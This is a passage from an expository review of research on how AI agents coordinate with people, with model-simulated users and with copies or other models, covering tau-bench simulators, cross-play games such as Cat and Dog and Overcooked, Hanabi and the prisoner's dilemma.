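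These counts allow a rough test for a similarity effect. Per 100 conversations, there were about 26 changes of opinion between two people, 35 between a person and an agent, and 42 between two agents. The rate for mixed conversations is almost halfway between the other two, as we would expect if agents simply changed their minds more readily than people and pairing two of them had no additional effect. But the mixed rate combines two opposite differences. People changed their minds less often with agents than with one another, while agents changed theirs more often with people than with other agents. The second difference is less certain because the ranges of plausible values overlap.

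The agents' readiness to change their minds was also partly a design choice, since Flamino and colleagues gave each agent a persona that included how stubborn or suggestible it was. A change of opinion is an imperfect measure of smoothness, because a player can move away from one partner's view and towards another's.

In an early version, all the agents used GPT-4 to write their messages, and their conversations quickly deteriorated as they replied to one another. The team partly solved the problem by giving Meta's Llama 2 a 50% chance of writing each reply instead. The all-agent games therefore mixed two models rather than testing exact copies of one, and both models are now several generations out of date.

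### Who adapts to whom

One explanation for the trouble in mixed pairs is that people refuse to adapt to a machine. Studies of accommodation, the tendency of speakers to adopt each other's way of talking, can test this. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) examined thousands of real conversations between people and ChatGPT in eight languages. For each type of word, Blevins calculated how much more often than usual one side used it right after the other had.

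In English, when a user mentioned one of 100 common nouns, the chance that ChatGPT would use it in its reply was on average 44 percentage points above its usual rate. The increase was 14 points for users replying to ChatGPT and 10 to 13 points in two collections of conversations between people. The increases were smaller for grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions, at 6.8 points for ChatGPT, 3.5 for its users and 2.0 to 3.6 for people talking to people. ChatGPT adapted more than its users did in all eight languages studied.

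So people adapted to ChatGPT about as much as they adapt to one another, while ChatGPT adapted far more than people do. Some of its repetition of nouns is probably unavoidable, since an answer about a file has to mention the file. But volunteers answering questions about the Ubuntu operating system, in one of the human collections, showed an increase of only 10 points. A more serious limitation is that the ChatGPT conversations involved only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The comparison with human conversations also covers only English.

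In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) found a similar imbalance in 1,319 English conversations with the later GPT-4o. They compared each message with the partner's previous message and with a random message from another conversation. The extra similarity to the actual partner was 1.8 times as large for the model as for the user. The model did most of its adapting in its first reply. Users moved towards the model gradually, and only in their use of words like "I" and "you". Part of that shift may be unrelated to AI, because people also said "I" less and less during ordinary phone calls.

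Kandra and colleagues found that two models' sentence structures grew more alike, but it was unclear then whether models adapt more than people do. These later studies suggest that they do, at least when talking to people. Two models that both adapt this strongly should converge quickly. But if models adapt this way to everyone, AI pairs would converge more smoothly even if the partners' similarity had no effect.

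People do speak to machines differently in other ways. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, used a language model to rate messages in which customers explained what they needed. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar than messages to chatbots. The messages were about equally clear and informative, however, so the chatbot still received the information it needed. Zhang and Yu work at Amazon and could not release the data for others to check.

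Together with the reference games, these findings make it hard to blame the friction on people's unwillingness to adapt. In one of the basket games, a human director adopted GPT-5.2's phrase "little feet" for a rabbit-shaped basket, while the model kept bringing back details that the director had dropped. In the tangram game, GPT-5 failed to build on descriptions that had worked for its human partner. Copying someone's words in the next reply is evidently easier for a model than keeping a name that both partners have come to understand. The debates are an exception, because people were slower to give way to agents, but this may be because they found the agents' arguments weaker. In the survey after the mixed games, people named agents as the least convincing player far more often than they named other people.

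*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) studied how people and AI agents interpret their partners' hints in the card game Hanabi. It compared how often plays failed with how often they should fail if hints meant only what they literally said. In human pairs, plays failed 26 percentage points less often than predicted, which suggests that the players were reading more into the hints. The difference was 16 points when people played with AI partners and about zero in AI pairs.

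The AI players followed fixed rules and were not language models, so their play is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would play. The people's behaviour is more informative. Their plays failed 14% of the time with a program that chose its hints by reasoning about intentions, and 34% of the time with one that did not. Judged on the literal information alone, the cards people chose looked about equally risky in both cases. Apparently, people took similar risks with both partners, and those risks succeeded more often when the hints carried the extra meaning people expected.

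## Experiments that replace the human user with a model

In many experiments, researchers keep the AI agent, tasks and scoring the same, but have a person play the user in some conversations and a language model in others. Apart from chance, any difference in the agent's success comes from the user. The design leaves out conversations between two humans, and it changes everything about the user at once, including similarity to the agent, manners, memory and how carefully the user follows instructions.

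### A test with 451 people and 31 simulators

The 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues used this design. Its tasks came from τ-bench, a collection of customer-service problems for an airline and a shop. The customer gets written instructions that the agent can't see, for example to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, can look up and change records but has to follow company policy. A program then checks whether the database is in the correct state. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people as customers and on up to 77.8% with models.

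The team recruited 451 people in the United States and had three people attempt each of 165 tasks. It then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The people were also playing a role, with the same private instructions as the simulators and no real flight or refund to lose, so a difference in stakes can't explain why the agent did better with most of the simulators than with people. Real customers may be harder to serve than these volunteers.

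To find out how closely the simulators behaved like people, Zhou and colleagues compared four aspects of the user's messages:

- **Communication style (D1)** includes the length of messages, how much that length varies, and politeness.
- **Information pattern (D2)** covers how much the user says in the first two messages and how many order numbers, email addresses and similar details each message contains.
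- **Clarification (D3)** covers expressions of doubt or certainty and the questions the user asks.
- **Error reaction (D4)** covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan.

Each aspect combines several features, and each feature gets a Dice score, which compares the simulator's figure M with the human figure H:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so GPT-4o's politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Equal percentages would give a score of 100.

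Two further scores concern the agent. For the calibration error (ECE), the team sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, took the gap between the agent's success with the simulator and with people in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. For the evaluation score (Eval), models and people rated the same conversations, and the score falls as their ratings diverge. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six:

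USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 76.0 across six scores, which ranged from 45.1 to 88.1. The human ceiling, which is how closely one group of participants matched another, was 92.7.

| Score | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
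| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Agent's success, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the second-lowest index of the 27 general-purpose models because it wrote and reacted so unlike a person. Yet it reproduced the agent's success rates with human users as closely as one group of people reproduced another's. A simulator can apparently predict an agent's success rates well without sounding human.

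Models also overrated the experience of dealing with the agent. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations that people had held, its scores were higher than theirs by 55% of the scale for how human-like the agent was and by 18% of the scale overall. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was done.

People judged 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it had marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. A customer may not notice a wrong entry in the database, and the program doesn't count acceptable solutions that its designers didn't foresee. The agent's higher success rate with models therefore means only that it left the database in the correct state more often.

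### Hard tasks and moderate ones

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared how often an agent succeeded with simulated and human customers. They had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times on each shop task in τ-bench, then chose three tasks at each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five. This selection set the simulated success rate on the 18 tasks at 50%. When people in the United States played the customer, the same agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

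The small overall difference hid larger differences in both directions. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones.

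Some of this pattern is probably chance. If the two models complete a task a fifth of the time, they will fail it five times in a row about once in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the task will count as impossible. Their success rate would then tend to rise on new attempts with any customer. When the team asked the simulator to be less polite and ran the 18 tasks again, 11 of them moved to a different level of difficulty. Success fell only from 50.0% to 46.7%, so politeness alone made little difference to the agent.

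The size of the gap also depended on which people took part. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate, but 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the team controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent may do better with people who write more like its training data, which would be another kind of likeness effect, but the study did not test this.

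### How a simulated customer could make the agent's work easier

Zhou and colleagues argue that simulators put the agent in an "easy mode". To serve a customer, the agent has to identify them, find the right order or booking, work out what they want, check it against policy and make the change. A simulator's typical behavior can make several of these steps easier.

The clearest example is that GPT-4o gives full information early. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273", had to try again after the agent failed to find the account, and later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. In the same role, GPT-4o gave the name and postcode in a full sentence, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and confirmed the item, order and refund method together. That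 conversation took three turns, and the agent had fewer fragments to put together and fewer chances to ask the wrong question. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's.

A customer who is truly unsure also makes more work for the agent, which has to search for the answer or ask questions that help the customer remember. Of two models playing the customer, one expressed doubt less often than people and the other more often. People did so in 7.3% of messages, compared with 3.0% for UserLM-8B, a small model tuned to imitate users, and 14.6% for GPT-4o. In a luggage exchange, the person was easier to help than GPT-4o, because the person gave a name and postcode straight away, while GPT-4o tried one email address after another and wrote that it was crossing its fingers.

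People and models also reacted differently to mistakes. When the agent opened the wrong flight booking, the person repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised, asked for help and told the agent to add three bags to the booking it had open. This conversation is smoother if we count disputes, but if the booking is wrong, the agent misses a correction it needed and the database check will record a failure. Zhou and colleagues counted accusations and changes of plan across all messages, not just those that followed an agent's error, so their figures don't show how often a missing objection changed the outcome.

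*UserProxyBench* (2026) casts doubt on how much early disclosure helps. It kept a GPT-5.5 agent fixed and changed only the simulated user, which moved the agent's average score from 0.644 to 0.796. The simulators' most common fault was revealing information too soon. Yet the agent's pass rate was on average only 4 percentage points lower in conversations with that fault than in those without it, and the direction of the difference varied by simulator and type of task. When the simulated user strayed from its goal, the pass rate was 52 points lower. These comparisons are observational, and simulated users may reveal more when a conversation is already going badly. Still, they suggest that the score depends far more on whether the simulated user keeps to its goal than on when it reveals details.

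That makes the simulators' competence a serious alternative to the "easy mode" explanation. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, matched for difficulty. The user alone was at fault in 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. The agent alone was at fault in 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. People misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. Some of the agent's higher success with simulators may therefore come from simulators following their instructions more carefully than people do.

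Attempts to make simulators more lifelike fit this pattern. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) used a newer version of the benchmark, on which the success rate with people was 61%. Among simulators built on Meta's Llama, the one with no added user profile came closest to that rate.

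### When one side knows what the other knows

A simulator that reveals its instructions early removes part of the gap in knowledge between the two sides. In their 2024 social scenarios, Zhou and colleagues removed the whole gap, either by letting the agents see each other's secrets or by having one model write both parts. This raised the scores, for reasons that depended on the task.

When two characters had to find a mutual friend, agents that could see each other's information scored about as well as the single model, and both did much better than agents with private information. Seeing the other's list of friends was enough to make the task easy. When the characters bargained over a second-hand item, agents that knew each other's target price still scored well below the single model. A seller who knows what the buyer hopes to pay may still refuse that price. The single model wrote both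 the buyer and the seller, so it could simply end the story with a deal.

The team then trained GPT-3.5 on conversations that a single model had written, to see whether that model's success would carry over. The training brought only limited improvement once each agent had private information again. The lesson for experimental design, regardless of how capable the models are, is that an agent can look socially skilled because it never has to find anything out.

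τ-bench is much closer to the version with private information, since the agent never sees the customer's instructions. Information can reach it only through what the customer writes. An experimenter can therefore vary the amount directly, as *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) does by keeping one simulator and controlling how much of the user's information gets through to the agent.

### Agreeable or alike?

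The habits that distinguish simulated users from human ones look much like those of an AI assistant. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) collected 2,124 conversations between 146 people and AI assistants, and 1,856 in which a model played the user. The users asked for help planning a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of study.

| Measure | People | Simulated users |
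|---|---|---|
| Conversations with only positive feedback | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| Conversations with a promise to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |
| Conversations with a polite tone | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Turns per conversation | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Tokens (words or word fragments) per user turn | 37 | 178 |

People more often built up their plans step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start. The assistant also made more false statements in conversations with people, perhaps because they asked for specifics such as weather forecasts and web links. Judges still rated the advice highly useful in almost all conversations of both kinds. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because simulated users always talked to GPT models, while people might get GPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. The two groups also had partly different tasks. But the choice of assistant is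 unlikely to explain differences as large as 99.8% against 4.7%.

Simulated users trained to be agreeable would approve of nearly any assistant, whether or not they resembled it. If likeness matters, an agent should do best with a simulator from its own model family, after we adjust for how well each does with other partners.

Training experiments bear on this question but don't settle it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several assistants from the same small Qwen2.5 model. One practised with a larger Qwen2.5 model instructed to act as a user. Another practised with a version of that larger model that the team had first trained on real people's messages to chatbots. Two other models scored the conversations out of 100.

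Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5, but the assistant scored only 72.9 with the simulator trained on human messages. The assistant trained with the human-message simulator scored 82.5 with that simulator and 88.7 with the role-playing one, which was not used in its training.

Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to work on a writing task with two assistants side by side. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the original 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the simulator built from human messages 58.1% of the time over the original and 57.3% over the one trained with the role-player. Enlarging this simulator significantly improved results on an automated test, but using a larger and more capable model as the role-player did not.

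So an assistant can become much smoother with a simulated partner without becoming any smoother with people. Shared lineage alone can't explain the difference between the two assistants, since both were trained with Qwen models as partners. Training the simulator on human messages made it less cooperative, but must also have made it less like the assistant, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

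*Not Every User Says It All* found a related effect after training two versions of a small agent, each with a different simulator. The simulators came from the same developer but differed in size. After brief training, each version did better than the other with the simulator it had practised on, by 3.9 points in one case and 8.8 in the other. Each version was trained only once and tested on 34 tasks, and which simulator was the better training partner depended on how long training lasted. The advantage came from practice with a particular partner rather than from similarity at the start.

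### Crossing simulators with agents

A direct test would pair each of several agents with each of several simulators. Seshadri and colleagues report such results for one agent, GPT-4o. Across all 115 shop tasks, it succeeded 67.8% of the time with GPT-4o as the customer, 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 71.3% with Kimi K2 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent did better with Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with a copy of itself, but the newer models may simply be better at playing customers, or may have seen the tasks in training. Results from one agent aren't enough to tell.

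Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five GPT and Gemini models as customers. The customer models kept roughly the same order on the User-Sim Index, which shows that the index doesn't depend heavily on the agent. But the index measures how closely the models resemble people, so it can't be used to determine whether a Gemini agent succeeds more often with a Gemini customer.

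*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a home in which an AI assistant sees through a person's smart glasses and tells them what to do. A second model usually plays the person, choosing among 36 commands such as walk, grab and open. The tasks include cleaning up broken glass and finding a lost wallet, and a program checks where the objects end up. For 36 of the tasks, the study paired each of four assistants with each of four models in the human role, and also with three real people who controlled the same simulated body.

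The table below gives the number of tasks completed out of 36, with averages calculated from the published results for each pair.

| Assistant | With its own model in the human role | With the other three models, average | With three people, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13 | 13.7 | 15.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
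| Average | 10.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 |

Every model appears equally often in both roles, so comparing the first two averages cancels out differences in general ability. The remaining similarity effect is 0.4 tasks out of 36, or about one percentage point, and nearly all of it comes from GPT-5.6. With so few tasks, we can't distinguish this effect from zero. Contrary to the hypothesis, the assistants also did slightly better with people than with models.

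In a separate test, the team measured what share of goals each of the 16 model pairings completed on three longer types of task. Every assistant did best with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the human role. If similarity between the models had been the main influence, each assistant would have done best with a copy of itself.

The agreement extended to individual tasks. With Claude Fable 5.1 as the assistant, Gemini in the human role had the same outcome as a given person on 84.3% of tasks on average, and two people had the same outcome on 85.2%. These figures count shared failures as well as shared successes, but they are still good evidence that a model can replace a person in this role without distorting the results much.

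The role is much narrower than a customer's, however. Wang, Wen and colleagues instructed the models to follow the assistant's guidance instead of their own intentions, and to ask when an instruction was unclear. A τ-bench agent has to draw out what the customer already wants, whereas in *InteractiveWorld* the assistant has to work out what should happen and the person mostly carries it out. That person has little occasion to withhold details, change their mind or dispute a refusal, so the habits that separate simulated customers from real ones have little chance to affect the outcome.

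The assistants' own weaknesses may also have hidden an effect of the partner, because an assistant that has lost track of the wallet will send a person and a model to the same wrong cupboard. Across the 12 models the team tried as assistants, between 70% and 86% of the first errors in failed tasks came from misreading the scene or forgetting what had happened.

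## Copies of one model compared with pairs of different models

*InteractiveWorld* is one of several experiments that pair each model both with itself and with other models. Researchers arrange the results in a cross-play table, with a row for each model in one role and a column for each model in the other. The diagonal cells give the scores for copies of the same model, and the other cells give the scores for pairs of different models. If similarity makes interaction smoother, scores should be better on the diagonal.

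As before, we have to allow for differences in ability. For models A and B, the calculation is:

similarity effect = (AA + BB) / 2 − (AB + BA) / 2

Here AB is the score with A in the first role and B in the second. The effect is zero when each model contributes only its own skill.

A large effect in such a table would show that similarity between models matters. A small effect is harder to interpret, because similarity may make no difference, or models from rival developers may already be so similar that swapping one for another changes little. An experiment can distinguish these explanations only if it also includes a human partner, or at least one that plays like a human.

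### Copies that cannot communicate

Sinishaw and colleagues tested models only with copies of themselves. They had 13 models play about 53,000 one-shot games, in which each copy knew that the others ran the same model but could not communicate with them or learn from earlier rounds. The games ranged from those that reward matching choices to those that reward different ones.

The scoring takes as its zero point a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone:

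- score = (a − N) / (O − N) if a is at least N
- score = (a − N) / (N − W) if a is below N

The players' joint payoff is a, the best possible is O, the worst possible is W, and N is their joint payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium. Suppose two players get 3 and 2 points if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each averages 1.2 points, so N is 2.4. If the players match, they earn 5 points together and score 1, and if they don't, they earn nothing and score −1.

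Several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did well when they could gain by acting alike. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in games that reward joint effort. But in anti-coordination games, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B scored below −0.5, which means that copies of each model kept choosing the same action when they needed to choose different ones. We would expect this reversal if copies share the same habits. Larger open-weight models did not do consistently better than smaller ones.

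The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium in almost every type of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 even in anti-coordination games. Two players who reason identically and have nothing to distinguish them would be very unlikely to score that high, so the copies probably used some difference between their prompts. Sinishaw and colleagues queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, and that difference may have been enough.

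Each model played only with copies of itself, so we can't tell whether the copies matched because they were copies or because any two capable models would have chosen the same actions.

### The Cat and Dog game

Hayler and colleagues did vary the partner. In their game with the lamp, called Cat and Dog, a player named Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, tries to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn on Bob's lamp or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. She can also end the game for 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for half a point.

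Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. If Alice uses the lamp instead, Bob has to guess what her signal means. If p is the chance that he guesses correctly, the pair can expect 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points, which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. "On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, so with a stranger p is about 0.5, and Alice should remove the wall.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently lit the lamp for a cat. This worked when Bob was also Gemini 3 Pro, but led to poor results with other models. Pairing two copies of a model did not always work, however. Grok 4.1 Fast lit the lamp whichever animal it saw, so its copy could not use the lamp to identify the animal. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points and failed in 53% of games.

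A later run gives a full cross-play table for four models. Each cell is the average of five games.

| Alice | Bob: Grok 4.5 | Bob: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bob: DeepSeek V3.2 | Bob: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | 3 | 7 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |

Copies average 4.5 points and pairs of different models average 2.9, a similarity effect of 1.6. But one wrong guess in place of a right one changes a cell by 4 points, so an effect this small could easily be chance. On average, even the copies did slightly worse than they would have by always removing the wall.

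The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without being told this. When told, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise lit the lamp for both animals. In two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, the rate of removing the wall after seeing a dog fell from over 95% to about half. The models acted as if a copy would share their code, but they had no consistent code. Sinishaw and colleagues told every model that its partner was a copy, so this may have affected the scores in their study too.

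Giving all the models a rule to avoid any signal that had an equally good alternative did help. Every pair in the table then scored 5. But in a ten-round version of the game, where players have time to establish a code, the rule reduced the score of copies of Grok 4.1 Fast from 96 points to 50 because they took the safe option every round.

### Programs written by the same model

Hayler and colleagues also asked five models to write programs that could play either role. This allows a finer comparison, because a program can be paired with itself, with a program the same model wrote in a separate run, or with one from a different model. The figures are averages over the five models, and those for the levers are calculated from each model's published score.

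| Game | Program with itself | Two programs from one model | Programs from different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ten-round signalling game | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Small card game | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Ten rounds of choosing levers | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

A program that plays both Alice and Bob uses the same code for both, so its high score with itself is unsurprising. Comparing the last two columns is more informative. In Cat and Dog, pairs of programs from the same model scored about three points higher than pairs from different models. But the same-model figure comes from only three pairs per model, and the uncertainty is almost as large as the difference.

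Scores also varied widely between models. GPT-5.2's programs averaged 9.5 with one another and −3.0 with other models' programs, while Claude Opus 4.5's averaged −7.5 with one another and 1.2 with other models' programs. Coming from the same model helped only if that model's programs consistently used the same rule. Many programs relied on ordering. Some put cat before dog and on before off, so they paired the cat with a lit lamp. Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, so they paired the cat with an unlit lamp.

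In the small card game, the labels made one code obvious, pairing action A with card 1 and action C with card 2. Different models found it as reliably as separate runs of one model did. So models from different developers can share a focal point, and when they do, using copies of one model gives no advantage.

In the lever game, programs did worst when paired with copies of themselves, perhaps because they were too alike. Two players score when they choose the same one of five levers, but each sees the levers in a different private order. A good solution is for one player to keep choosing the same lever while the other tries different ones. Two identical programs are likely to both stay or both search. Hayler and colleagues point to a similar problem with two Waymo cars that met at a narrow passage, where each tried to let the other through. Such caution works well with human drivers, who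 go first.

### Programs that prepare for unfamiliar partners

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* reports much better results with newer models. Chirra and colleagues gave each model two hours to write a program, test it against itself and revise it. Each run started from scratch with a differently worded prompt. The finished program played without further help from the model.

The table below shows the published scores, averaged over six kitchens from the newer version of *Overcooked*. The older methods are self-play and Other-Play, which discourages arbitrary codes.

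| Method or model | With itself | With a partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 147 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 178 | 156 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's programs lost about a quarter of their score when paired with a program from another run, while those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost about 5%. The losses were larger in some kitchens where players have to work out a convention during the game. In one of these, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 209 to 120.

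Programs from one developer's model also worked with programs from another's. In every kitchen and every version of Yokai, a cooperative memory game with face-down cards, these mixed pairs scored higher than the best older method did when its separate runs were paired with each other. Among pairs of different models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 generally did best. They belong to different families, so ability seems to have mattered more than family.

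The models may have seen some of these games in training. Both Claude models correctly named all six kitchens when asked, while GPT-6 Astra named none. No model could reconstruct a layout exactly. In two new kitchens, Astra's programs scored 74 and 81 when paired with themselves, and 66 and 77 when paired with programs from other runs, so memory of the original layouts is unlikely to explain the results.

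### Is greater capability closing the gap?

Within *Overcooked*, the stronger models lose less when the partner changes, but this depends on the goal they are given. When Chirra and colleagues asked instead for the highest possible self-play score, more capable models produced programs that did better with themselves but lost more with partners from other runs. Greater capability evidently helps a model pursue either goal.

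Telling models to prepare for strangers isn't enough, because Hayler and colleagues had done that too. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 took part in both studies. In Cat and Dog, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall only 6% to 11% of the time, far less than the older GPT-5.2, and otherwise gambled on a signal. Yet its *Overcooked* programs kept almost 90% of their score across runs. At least two differences between the tasks could explain this. In *Overcooked*, a cook can watch its partner and adjust, whereas in Cat and Dog, Bob sees the lamp only once. The *Overcooked* programs also went through two hours of testing and revision, and a further experiment suggested that revision was essential for consistently good results with new partners.

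More reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In Cat and Dog, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 0% of the time at the low reasoning setting and 74% of the time at the high setting. But the same increase in reasoning lowered the average score of the smaller GPT-5 mini from 3.2 to 0.9, because it more often assumed that a shared code existed.

### Partners that play like people

Chirra and colleagues also tested their Hanabi programs with bots trained on human games, a humanlike partner that most cross-play tables lack. Two of these bots playing together average 23.8 points out of 25. The shortfall in the table is the average score of the two same-kind pairs minus the score of the mixed pair. This is the similarity effect from the start of this section, with the bots as model B.

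| Agent | Two separate runs together | With bots trained on human games | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with extra randomness | 24.4 | 11.6 | 12.5 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.8 | 19.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.4 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 2.3 |

The agents in the top row learned by self-play, with extra randomness to discourage arbitrary habits. Agents from separate runs scored almost perfectly with one another, but less than half as much with the humanlike bots. So agents can pass a cross-play test with one another and still coordinate badly with anyone who plays like a person. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning, which limits what they may read into a partner's past moves, did much better.

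Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored about the same with the bots as with one another. Because the bots are better players, a pair with one bot in it should have scored higher than two of Fable's programs, so the similar scores suggest some similarity effect. The mixed pairs' shortfall is small compared with that of the older agents.

Knowing the partner's conventions can remove most of such a shortfall. Another bot follows a written set of conventions that human Hanabi players use. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 with that bot when the model had no description of the conventions and 20.3 when it had one. The second score is close to the 21.1 that two copies of the bot score together. The description didn't help with the bots trained on human games. Fable's programs improved because it had read the particular conventions its partner used, not because it resembled its partner.

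In one nine-card version of Yokai, programs from separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9 points and programs from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra averaged 6.5, while human pairs averaged 5.7. This comparison is rough, since the human average comes from only 25 games, and nobody tested pairs of one person and one program.

### When the weaker partner decides the result

Language models can also play Hanabi by choosing each move themselves. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) put one Grok-3-mini agent into teams where all the other agents were o4-mini. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between, as we would expect if each model contributed its own skill and mixing them caused no extra trouble. This is preliminary evidence from one pair of models, both now old.

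In other tasks, one partner can spoil the result. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with copies of themselves and with one another. When asked for an action without reasoning first, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round with copies and with each other, including across model families. Llama-3-8B almost always defected, and both partners defected almost constantly in every pair that included it.

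Llama-3-70B therefore cooperated perfectly with two models from another company but poorly with Llama-3-8B, the smaller model from its own family. This is probably because Llama-3-8B defects and the larger model defects in response.

As in the matching games discussed earlier, a difference in habits alone can produce a similarity effect. If one player always cooperates and the other never does, copies of the first always reach mutual cooperation and no other pair ever does. The formula then gives a similarity effect of 50 percentage points, although neither player responds to whether the other is similar. An experiment therefore needs models that differ in origin but behave the same way. Llama-3-70B and the Qwen models meet that condition here, and the effect between them is zero.

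Their cooperation also depended on wording. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the actions from "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "Circle" and "Square", the three larger models cooperated with their own copies only 36% to 52% of the time. They had therefore been responding to the original words rather than to anything about their partner.

### What happens when two models keep talking

Open-ended conversations have no score, so researchers have to examine where they lead. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. Over 90% of conversations between copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and then to symbols with very few words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. One proposed explanation is that each copy responds slightly more warmly than the other did, so a small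 shared tendency grows over many turns. These conversations have no disputes, but they also accomplish nothing. Without a comparison to other partners, they don't show that the effect depends on the partners being copies.

Ko and Geiping compared debates between copies of one model with debates between different models. Most of the models took part in both kinds. In each debate, two agents argued for and against a proposal on one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. A program converted each message into a list of 384 numbers, so that messages with similar meanings had similar lists. Ko and Geiping then subtracted the average for each topic, which left differences in how the models argued.

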